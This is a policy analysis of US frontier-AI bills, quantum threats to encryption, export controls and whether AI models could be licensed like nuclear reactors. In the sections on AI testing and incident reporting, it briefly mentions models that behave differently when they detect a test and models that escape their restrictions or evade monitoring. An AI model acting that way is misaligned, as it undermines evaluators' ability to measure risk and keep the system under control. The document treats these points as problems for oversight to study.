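Hashim and colleagues counted three serious proposals on frontier AI by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. The White House was trying to remove such laws a year earlier.

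| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Control over release | Government can block a dangerous model, but sets no binding standards | Developer needs approval first | Model must meet federal standards, and the commerce secretary can block it |

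The FRONTIER Act would require the least of developers. Without a binding standard, officials could find it difficult to block a model, because they would have to argue each time about what counts as dangerous, probably against a company with more experts. The MONITOR Act avoids this by requiring developers to get approval first. Both bills rely on independent organizations for testing, so a great deal would depend on who chose and paid them.

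The SAFE AI Act would come closest to dealing with the incidents of 2026, because government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before it released them. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The act would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities, or require a certain amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. No other American proposal they discuss goes that far. It would also give a small agency a very hard judgment, since there is no agreed way to measure whether models are gaining abilities too fast.

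Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Some delay is reasonable, because the government would have to hire evaluators and write standards. But even if Congress passed the bill at once, the voluntary tests and audits would remain the main routine check until at least mid-2028, and a developer may release several generations of models in that time.

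It is unlikely to do so. Maloy is the only Republican backing any of the three proposals, and unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control Congress and could reintroduce the bills, but to enact them they would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Trump's task force is due to finish its work about six weeks after the new Congress begins.

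## Quantum technology: controls without a safety regulator

No American agency licenses quantum computers or inspects them for public safety. This gap is easier to defend than the gaps in AI oversight. Most designs use chips inside a very cold refrigerator or atoms held in place by lasers, and the worst accident would injure people in the same room, whom ordinary workplace rules already protect. A quantum computer could do serious harm only by working as intended, if someone used it to break today's encryption and expose the data of people who still rely on it.

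Replacing the encryption protects those people better than a license would, because it works against every code-breaking machine, whoever builds it. An American regulator could stop an American company from building one, but not a Chinese company, and the data would be just as exposed. The US government has therefore put its safety effort into changing the encryption, and it uses export controls to keep the best machines away from rivals.

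### How a quantum computer would break encryption

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers must agree on a secret key while eavesdroppers may be listening. They do this with public-key cryptography, in which each private key has a matching public key that anyone may see. They then use the secret key to encrypt the traffic with a faster cipher. The owner of a private key can also use it to sign a software update, so others can check where the update came from.

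In RSA, one of the two common kinds, the public key contains a large number N, the product of two secret prime numbers. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) deals with a widely used size, RSA-2048, in which N has 2,048 binary digits (about 617 decimal ones). Anyone who finds the two primes can work out the private key. Shor's method finds them indirectly, as a tiny example with N = 15 shows:

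1. Pick a number that shares no factor with 15, such as 7.
2. Multiply 7 by itself repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1, then 7, 4, 13, 1 again. They repeat every four steps, so the period is 4.
3. Raise 7 to half the period. That gives 49, which leaves a remainder of 4.
4. Subtract 1 from 4 and add 1 to 4. The results, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15.

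With a larger N, the last step gives two numbers that usually each share a factor with N, and an ordinary computer can extract the factors quickly. Only the second step is hard, because the period of a 617-digit number is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer can put its qubits into a combination of a vast number of exponents and calculate the remainders for all of them together. It then cancels out most of the possibilities that don't fit the period, so reading the result reveals the period.

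The other common kind is elliptic curve cryptography. It uses a curve with a rule for adding two points to get a third. The public key is a fixed starting point added to itself a secret number of times, and a variant of Shor's method finds that number. Elliptic curve keys are typically 256 bits, much shorter than RSA keys, so a smaller quantum computer could break them.

An attacker can start before the quantum computer exists. The messages that set up a key travel over the same network as the encrypted traffic, so an intelligence service can record both and decrypt the traffic years later. This is usually called "harvest now, decrypt later" (The Hacker News, 2026). Better encryption cannot protect traffic that has already been recorded. Signatures are less urgent in this respect because an attacker cannot use the computer to forge them until it exists.

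### How large a machine it would take

Estimates of the necessary machine have fallen quickly.

| Date of estimate | Encryption | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | Superconducting |
| May 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Superconducting |
| March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes | Superconducting |
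| 2026 | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month | Superconducting, with many more connections |
| October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | "Cat" qubits |

The last row comes from *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026). Cat qubits suppress one of the two main kinds of error by design, so they would need much less error correction than usual if engineers can make enough of them work. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) cites an even lower figure, about 10,000 qubits made of individual atoms.

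These numbers depend heavily on hardware that nobody has built at such a scale. The design with under 100,000 qubits connects each qubit to ten others. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a simpler machine with half a million qubits is better understood and probably easier to build. The first two rows make similar assumptions about hardware, and the estimate fell about twentyfold between them in six years because algorithms and error correction improved. An official who plans only around progress in hardware will therefore expect the danger too late.

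### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, proposed a simple way to decide when to start replacing encryption. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years it will take to change the encryption, and z the number of years until a machine can break the old kind. There is a problem if

x + y > z.

This is because people will keep sending data under the old encryption until the change is complete, y years from now. The last of those data must stay secret for another x years. If the machine arrives before those x years end, anyone who recorded the data can read them while they still need to be secret.

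In December 2026 the federal deadline for changing how the most important systems set up keys was four years away, so y = 4. Nobody knows z, but IBM's roadmap gives one value to try. In 2025 the company planned a machine with 2,000 logical (that is, reliable) qubits for 2033. According to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026), 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million basic operations of one demanding type would break a 256-bit elliptic curve key. IBM's machine would be about large enough, which makes z about 7. Then x + 4 > 7 for any data that must stay secret for more than three years, such as tax records and medical files. Under the earlier federal target of 2035, y was 9, so even data that needed no lasting secrecy would have been at risk.

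IBM could miss its date by years, so the table shows how long the world would have to go without a code-breaking machine for data to stay safe.

| Data must stay secret for | Change complete by end of 2035 | By end of 2030 | By mid-2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | End of 2036 | End of 2031 | Mid-2028 |
| 10 years | End of 2045 | End of 2040 | Mid-2037 |
| 25 years | End of 2060 | End of 2055 | Mid-2052 |

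Moving the deadline five years earlier helps, but it may not be enough to protect long-lived secrets. An informant's identity may need protection for 25 years, and few experts would bet against such a machine existing before 2055. The deadline makes no difference for data that somebody has already recorded, which is at risk if x is greater than z.

### The two orders of June 2026

On 22 June 2026 Trump signed two executive orders on quantum technology. One is meant to help companies build large quantum computers sooner, and the other to shorten the time it takes to switch to encryption designed to resist them.

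Executive Order 14413, *Ushering in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation*, starts the national effort to build a quantum computer for science and deliver at least one to an Energy Department site. Trump gave officials 180 days, until 19 December, to update the national quantum strategy. He told the Commerce Department to consider advance market commitments, in which the government promises to buy a product before it exists. Companies would also get help with supply chains, access to military chip-making facilities and more trained workers.

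The order sets no date for the scientific computer. Its only 2028 deadline is for putting at least three new quantum sensors into use. Energy Secretary Chris Wright came closest to giving a date for the computer when he promised error-corrected quantum computing "during this administration", according to Defense One's *Executive orders seek to hasten quantum computing—and guard against its use* (2026). The administration ends in January 2029. The first such machine would probably be much too small to break encryption.

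Trump's companion order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026; Executive Order 14412), requires federal agencies to use post-quantum cryptography to set up keys by 31 December 2030 and for digital signatures by 31 December 2031, but only in their most valuable and sensitive systems. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, overstates the order's scope by describing it as moving the whole federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. Military and intelligence systems follow a separate schedule that requires new purchases to use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027.

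The order also starts a rulemaking that would require many federal contractors to comply by the end of 2030. Owners of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure get help with planning but no deadline. Trump added no money for any of this, although finding every use of old encryption in a large organization can take years. Chris Hickman of Keyfactor told Otto that the change would be hardest for infrastructure operators short of money and staff. He is probably right, although Keyfactor sells encryption management.

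Companies that build quantum computers therefore get faster development and possible government customers, while users of encryption have to replace it and pay most of the cost. Giving users this duty makes sense, because only they can replace their own encryption. Making them pay for it is harder to justify, since the companies will profit from quantum computers and users such as small water utilities won't.

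The government will get some information about companies' progress in quantum computing. Executive Order 14413 creates a national center to assess the performance of quantum computers, and intelligence and defense officials must report each year on how larger commercial machines affect national security, including the switch to new encryption. But a company doesn't have to tell anyone that its machine is close to breaking an encryption key, and a company that rents out time on its quantum computer doesn't have to check what customers run on it. Requiring both would cost little, because very few companies could build such a machine, and would not involve licensing. These duties would provide some warning and make it harder for a criminal to rent a code-breaking computer.

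### What AI has weakened

In late 2026, AI models found weaknesses in encryption that were unrelated to progress in building quantum computers. Two separate discoveries became public within days of each other, and many people confused them.

Anthropic published the first on 30 November, in four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. One describes a new quantum attack on two of those standards, ML-KEM (for setting up keys) and ML-DSA (for digital signatures). In *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, Martin (2026) reports that a panel of cryptographers estimated the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, even against the lowest security levels. The lowest level of ML-KEM is meant to be about as hard to break as guessing a 128-bit key, which takes at most 2¹²⁸ tries, so the new attack is far slower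 than existing methods. The other three papers support the security of lattice cryptography. Researchers will probably improve the attack, and Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run.

The second discovery is more serious and still mostly secret. On 2 December the White House's cyber office (ONCD), the code-breaking agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) announced that American AI companies had found problems affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that each had found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They added that the findings were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the post-quantum standards.

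Neither the government nor the companies have named the affected encryption. The New York Times reported on 7 December that it was a version of elliptic curve cryptography and that an attacker would not need a quantum computer, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026). *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects other clues. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be an attack on common 256-bit curves. A source trusted by the security writer Bruce Schneier told him that one of these curves, P-256, was "broken", though cryptographers also use that word for impractical attacks.

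| | Lattice papers | Undisclosed findings |
|---|---|---|
| What they weaken | ML-KEM and ML-DSA, in theory only | Reportedly a version of elliptic curve cryptography |
| Quantum computer needed? | Yes | Reportedly not |
| Cost of an attack | Far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations | Not public |
| What they leave intact | The standards in practice, and lattices with less structure | The post-quantum standards |

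No public evidence shows that either discovery weakens RSA. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, nevertheless advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. He had received a briefing, but his advice may have been a precaution.

If the reports about elliptic curves are right, z is now the time until anyone has a practical attack, quantum or not, and for some curves that could be short. Companies are preparing for that possibility. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to change their systems in the first half of 2027. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), a security newsletter, reports that on 15 March 2027 Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting P-256 keys held by the authorities that vouch for websites. Cloudflare has moved its target from 2029 to 2027.

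About 70 percent of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare already has some protection from ML-KEM, usually combined with an older algorithm so that an attacker has to break both to recover the key. This is a good reason to combine methods that rest on different mathematics, as the panel of cryptographers advised. Soghoian, an independent security expert, warns that a rushed change could itself cause outages, and that secrecy makes this more likely because organizations can't tell which systems to fix first.

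### Export controls on the three technologies

Export controls determine who may have a technology, not how safe it is. A reactor approved for export can still melt down, and an American company could misuse a quantum computer without sending it abroad.

| | Quantum equipment | AI chips | Nuclear know-how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main basis | Commerce Department rule of September 2024 | Commerce Department rules since October 2022 | Atomic Energy Act of 1954 |
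| What may need permission | Advanced computers, their cooling equipment and related technology | Powerful chips and the machines that make them | Sharing reactor designs, training or advice |
| Main fear | A rival's military and code-breakers | China's military and its AI developers | The spread of nuclear weapons |
| Treatment of allies | No individual license for countries with equivalent controls | Few restrictions for close allies | General permission for listed countries |

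The quantum rule covers computers with as few as 34 qubits if they make very few errors, and any computer with 2,000 or more. A 34-qubit machine is no danger to encryption, since its state can be described with 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) numbers, which fit in the memory of a large ordinary server. The rule is meant to keep the skill of making good qubits from spreading, long before anyone can use them to break codes.

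The chip rules apply to products that companies already sell in huge numbers, so they have a more immediate effect and cost companies more in lost sales. They also change with trade policy. The Trump administration dropped Biden's plan for worldwide limits in May 2025, and that December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the U.S. government received 25 percent of the revenue. The payment would not reduce any danger from China having the chip.

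Nuclear controls are the oldest and cover the most. An American engineer who helps a foreign company design a reactor may need the Energy Department's permission, even if the engineer provides only advice. Exporting a reactor also requires an NRC license and an agreement in which the buyer's government promises not to use American technology for weapons. Trump's May 2025 orders called for at least 20 new agreements of this kind, mainly to open markets. Nuclear controls have had an advantage over the others because a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and which inspectors can count.

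The main objection to controls on quantum technology is that they slow research with allies. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in an American laboratory counts as an export to that person's home country. Quantum research depends on such colleagues and on foreign equipment, including refrigerators from Finland. The exemption for countries with equivalent controls partly answers this objection, and Britain, Canada, France and several others adopted nearly the same thresholds in 2024. It helps less with a researcher from India or a supplier in a country that hasn't passed matching rules. In the June order, Trump told officials to coordinate export controls with allies and not to burden American quantum innovation "unduly", but he didn't explain what to do when the two aims conflict.

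### Controlling mathematics

The NSA is now considering controls on cryptographic knowledge. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, describes proposed rules under which people at AI companies would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography research. The NSA would see important findings first. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused such work at the NSA's request. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be legal requirements or who would enforce them.

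There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because publishing a working attack before people can replace the encryption would help criminals. Delaying publication while companies fix their systems is normal practice in computer security. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide who sees such results and when.

Stopping the research is much harder to defend. The pause has set Anthropic back nearly two months, according to one of Reuters' sources, who said that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, foreign researchers could find the same weaknesses soon, while the Americans best placed to look for more are idle. Clearances would shut out many foreign experts who work for American companies, and some could lose access to their own results. The NSA also has a conflict of interest like the old AEC's,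 since it both breaks other countries' codes and helps protect American ones.

Recent experience with quantum algorithms suggests that secrecy would not last long anyway. The elliptic curve estimate published in March 2026 withheld the design of its quantum circuits and included only a mathematical proof that they had the stated properties. By June, an independent group had openly published a design that required similar computing resources.

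## Whether AI could be licensed like a reactor

New encryption protects people from quantum computers better than a license would. No comparable protection exists against a dangerous AI model, which is one reason people have proposed licensing the most capable models the way the government licenses reactors.

### The proposal

In its strict form, the proposal would bar companies from training or releasing a model above some threshold until a public authority approves it. The threshold could be the computing power used in training or the abilities the model shows in tests. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) identifies three points at which the authority could withhold approval: before training, before the developer publishes the weights, and before it sells access to a model on its own computers. A regulator might reasonably be strictest about publishing weights, because a developer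 can cut off access later but cannot recall weights it has published.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests phasing in a licensing requirement. Companies would first tell the government about planned training runs. Later, they might have to submit a risk assessment covering the model's expected abilities, their security and their testing plans. Eventually, they might need approval before starting a run.

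The MONITOR Act, proposed in Congress, would require approval before release. OpenAI wants mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company has also suggested that developers agree on a series of limits and show that their safeguards work before passing each one. It did not specify where the limits would be or how a developer would pass. Steven Koonin, writing for the Hoover Institution (2026), says much of the AI research community has called for oversight, though only some of the proposals include approval before release.

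Trump's June order ruled out using its frontier-model section as a basis for licensing. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) prefers applying existing laws to AI in each industry. He asks who would set the criteria and decide whether a model was safe enough. He also doubts that anyone could enforce a pause on self-improving AI without clearly defining the term, since the pause might or might not cover a programmer who uses an AI agent to speed up training.

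### The argument from reactors

The argument by analogy has three premises:

1. Reactors and frontier models can both cause a catastrophe.
2. Their developers would not pay the full cost of one, so they will take more risk than the public would accept.
3. Prior approval has kept reactors safe.

The conclusion is that the government should approve frontier models in advance too.

Experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, but a small chance of a very large harm would be enough to support the argument for licensing. The premise about costs is sound, since no AI company could compensate the victims of a pandemic. But it also supports compulsory insurance or strict liability, at least for harms small enough for a company or insurer to cover.

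The premise about prior approval is the weakest. The reactors that melted down at Three Mile Island and Fukushima all had government approval. Besides licenses, American reactors have had resident inspectors, incident reports, a regulator that can shut them down and an industry body that grades them. Nobody has separated the effect of the license from the effect of these other safeguards, so the nuclear record supports copying the whole system more than copying the license alone.

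Approval also helps only if the regulator can tell a safe design from a dangerous one. For reactors, engineers have a method for this.

### How engineers calculate reactor risk

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often a complex system will fail by breaking the failure into smaller events. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, analysts ask what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. They start with an "initiating event", such as a broken pipe, and draw an event tree, which branches each time a safety system or an operator works or fails. Multiplying the frequency of the initiating event by the probabilities along a branch gives the frequency of that accident.

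Here is one branch, with invented numbers.

| Event | Chance | Frequency of the accident getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The normal supply of cooling water stops | 0.1 a year | Once in 10 years |
| The first backup pump fails | 0.01 | Once in 1,000 years |
| The second backup pump fails | 0.02 | Once in 50,000 years |
| Operators don't lower the pressure in time to use other pumps | 0.05 | Once in 1,000,000 years |

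Analysts estimate the chance that a pump fails with a fault tree, which works backwards from the failure to its possible causes. If the motor fails to start 0.4 percent of the time, a valve sticks 0.3 percent of the time and the power is out 0.3 percent of the time, the pump fails about 1 percent of the time. Analysts then add up the frequencies of every branch that ends in damage to the fuel to get the core damage frequency, expressed per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year).

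Multiplying the probabilities understates the risk if one cause can disable several systems. If a flood that knocks out every pump happens once in 10,000 years, that event alone is a hundred times as likely as the whole branch in the table. The tsunami at Fukushima disabled most of the backup generators in this way, so a calculation that treated their failures as unrelated would have put the risk far too low.

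In a 2016 review, the NRC collected estimates of the chance of core damage at 61 American reactors. They ranged from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, with a median of about 1 in 20,000. The agency's goal is to stay below 1 in 10,000, according to *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*. If all 94 American reactors were at the median, one of them would suffer core damage about every 210 years.

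Actual accidents suggest a higher frequency. Estimates from worldwide accident records range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500 per reactor-year, depending on which reactors the analyst includes and whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three. The NRC gets about 3 in 10,000 for the United States alone, based on one core damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years. That would mean an accident somewhere in the country about every 35 years, although one accident is very little evidence. The NRC objects that such statistics treat all plants as identical and ignore improvements since Three Mile Island. This is a good reason to prefer calculations for an individual plant, though the gap between those calculations and the accident record is a reason not to trust them too much.

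### Why AI tests give no such number

Evaluators mostly test AI models by giving them many tasks, including attempts to make them misbehave, and recording what they do. If the chance of a harmful response is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent tests is about e⁻ⁿᵖ. This falls to 5 percent when *np* is about 3, so after 10,000 tests with no harmful response, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model that answers 100 million requests a day would give 30,000 harmful responses a day. This limit holds only if the tests resemble real use, but criminals choose their requests deliberately, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

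Core damage is too rare to measure by sampling, so reactor analysts study parts such as pumps and valves, which fail often enough to count. AI researchers don't know of equivalent parts inside a model whose separate failures add up to a catastrophe. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on the best available method, although the EU's code of practice tells developers to use "state of the art" methods. The nuclear approach also assumes that analysts can list most of the ways a system could fail. According to *Dark Speculation* (2025), the central limitation of AI risk analysis is that analysts can't assign probabilities to disasters they haven't thought of.

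Misuse is easier to break into steps. A cyberattack might require a capable attacker, a useful answer from the model, a way into the target and defenders who don't notice in time. But if experts estimate the probability of each of five steps at anywhere from 10 to 50 percent, the combined probability ranges from 1 in 100,000 to about 3 in 100. Unlike a broken valve in a reactor, an attacker who fails at one step will also try another way.

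*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts the nuclear method by tracing paths from a model's abilities to harm. Assessors put each risk in a band and write down their assumptions. This makes disagreements easier to see, but the bands are based on judgment instead of failure records.

Supporters of licensing can reply that a regulator doesn't need a numerical estimate of risk. The Atomic Energy Commission licensed reactors for well over a decade before the first large study of this kind appeared in 1975. The commission relied on safety margins and several layers of protection. The containment building at Three Mile Island worked even though nobody had predicted that exact accident. An AI regulator could likewise require developers to isolate a model from the internet while they train and test it. The comparison is weaker after release,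 because an AI product has to connect to people and other computers to be useful.

### What a license would have to control

A reactor's design changes slowly after approval, and the NRC can compare the core damage frequency before and after a proposed change. Developers update AI models far more often. A model can also become more dangerous without any change to its weights, if someone connects it to better tools or finds a better way to instruct it. A license could allow minor updates and require new tests after major ones, but the regulator would have to decide which updates were minor before knowing their effects.

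Because AI models can be copied, prior approval is both more important and less reliable for them than for reactors. The NRC can shut down a faulty reactor years after licensing it, but no authority can shut down every copy of a model whose weights have been published, so approval before publication may be the only effective control. But a single theft could put an unlicensed copy outside the regulator's control, so a license would have to cover the developer's security as well as the model.

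The small number of frontier developers would make licensing easier. The six companies that signed the White House accord include most of the leading American ones, and a regulator could know each of them well. But other companies can usually reach the same abilities later with less computing power. If the computing threshold for a license stays fixed, dangerous models will eventually fall below it. If the regulator keeps lowering it, more and more small companies and universities will need licenses. An American license also wouldn't bind a Chinese developer. That is true of reactors too, but an accident at a Chinese reactor would mostly harm people in China, while anyone in the world could use a Chinese model to attack an American hospital.

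Inspectors can detect an unlicensed reactor fairly easily. The largest AI training runs are also hard to hide because they need huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, but an inspector outside the building can't tell whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that would need a digital license to carry out a very large training run. The licensing authority could let the license expire if the developer broke the rules. Chips already in use lack this feature, and whoever issued the licenses would have great power over the industry. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are more optimistic that outsiders can verify and audit limits on development. That is plausible if a company lets auditors in, but much less so if it is hiding a project.

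Regulators therefore cannot yet base an AI license on a calculated accident rate. They could still license models on the basis of tests, security and a developer's written argument, as long as they were willing to refuse a license when the argument was poor.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The developer has to make the case for safety, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that the system is dangerous.

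Suppose a developer claims that its model can't significantly help an amateur make a biological weapon. Its evidence might be a trial in which amateurs who used the model did no better than amateurs who used a search engine. For the trial to support the claim, the developer also has to argue that it covered the hardest steps, that the participants knew how to get the most out of the model, and that nobody will be able to retrain the model to be more helpful. If thieves could steal the weights, they could retrain the model, and the trial would no longer support the claim.

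*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage companies to write safety cases and consider using them to check compliance with future regulation. After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, called for structured safety documents before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, described safeguards for each stage of a model's life: isolating it during research, testing and closely monitoring it while staff use it, and guarding against misuse and misbehavior after release. A safety case would have to argue that these safeguards are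 enough.

Feakins and colleagues had criticized earlier AI safety cases for starting too late. Engineers justify calling an aircraft safe by citing decisions they made throughout its design as well as its test results. Most AI safety cases instead relied on testers having found nothing wrong with the finished model. One published example cited test evidence for a claim about cyberattacks without explaining how the evidence supported it. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this criticism because they cover training.

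A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise, which safety engineers call "paper safety". After a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that its safety case had missed the dangers that mattered, largely because its writers assumed the aircraft was already safe. An AI company with a release date has a similar reason to assume its system is safe. The part of the method that most needs copying is the requirement to convince a regulator, which nuclear operators face and OpenAI does not.

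### An international agency for AI

Some leaders of AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, have looked to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model for AI oversight. National regulators, not the IAEA, license reactors. The IAEA's inspectors check that governments aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. An "IAEA for AI" would therefore supplement national licensing, and arguments against either don't automatically apply to the other.

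The best-known objection comes from Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They argue that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology and no ingredient as easy to withhold as enriched uranium or plutonium, since smugglers can move chips, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. They add that an advantage in AI is a matter of degree, whereas a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't. They conclude that a system built on export controls can't stop the spread of AI.

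This is a strong argument against a non-proliferation treaty, but it mostly doesn't apply to domestic licensing. One of the models Horowitz and Kahn prefer is the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) adds that civil and military uses are sharply divided in nuclear programs but not in AI. The uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction usually makes up less than 5 percent of the uranium in reactor fuel and around 90 percent in weapons material, so an inspector can measure the difference. In AI, the same chips can train a medical model or a hacking model.

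The usual proposal is to control chips. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. In one, Mauricio Baker argues that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as nuclear arms control if governments concentrate on hardware and develop verification methods early. Others stress the IAEA's trouble with enforcement and the lack of agreement about how dangerous AI is. Politics may be the larger obstacle. The Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy because it expected the plan to preserve American dominance, and the Chinese government could easily see an American-led AI agency the same way.

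Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even where it fails, because we also learn from finding out why a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI. That is fair, but it is a much weaker claim than politicians make when they call for an IAEA for AI.

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the think tank RAND, argues that the right form of governance depends on the kind of AI. Nuclear-style governance may suit AI that poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. Dangerous AI that is widely accessible may need something closer to the governance of genetic engineering, and low-risk AI something closer to that of the internet. A model that runs only in its developer's data centers fits the first group fairly well, but it no longer does once the developer publishes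 the weights.

### What transfers without a license

Several nuclear practices would work for AI even if Congress never required a license. The Energy Department sorts its nuclear facilities into hazard categories, mainly by how much harm the material inside could do, and sets safeguards for each category. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have federal agencies publish a similar scale for AI within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Officials could rank models by their most dangerous ability without calculating the chance of an accident, but they would still have to agree on what level of ability is too dangerous.

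The same proposal would place federal examiners inside the leading AI companies, as the NRC places resident inspectors at nuclear plants. An examiner could read training logs and internal test results without waiting for a finished report. OpenAI has begun a voluntary version, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, are assessing its models and safeguards on site, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. They probably have more technical skill than a new federal office would, but OpenAI invited them, and they can't order it to stop anything.

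Incident reporting is the easiest part of nuclear regulation to apply to AI, because it requires neither a risk calculation nor a decision about which models to allow. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that include it, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). One work in Hatz's review recommends that developers decide beforehand which events they must report, which would leave them less room to explain away an embarrassing one. The reports also have to reach other developers, unlike the warning after Davis-Besse, which never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

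Years of such reports would also give analysts some of the failure records they now lack. They could count how often models escape their restrictions, how often monitoring catches them, and how often the restrictions and monitoring fail together. Reactor analysts needed the same kind of data before they could estimate the probabilities in their event trees.

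## The argument for speed

Incident records take years to build up, and many American officials think the country can't wait that long. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up, which he called "pacing the frontier". *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported him, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter on the subject. On 15 September the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, repeats his remarks from a Reuters report.

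Johnson was making a race argument, which has four premises:

1. Rivals are close behind.
2. Whoever arrives first gets a lasting advantage.
3. Safety rules slow the leader more than the rival.
4. A rival's lead would be worse than the extra risk of hurrying.

If any of them is false, the argument fails for that technology.

### How close the rivals are

China is close behind the United States in the quality of its AI models but has far less computing capacity. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, while the United States kept its lead in the number and quality of its chips. In late 2026, the best Chinese models are still some months behind. The United States has also kept its chip lead, which Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts at about nine to one in total computing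 capacity for AI.

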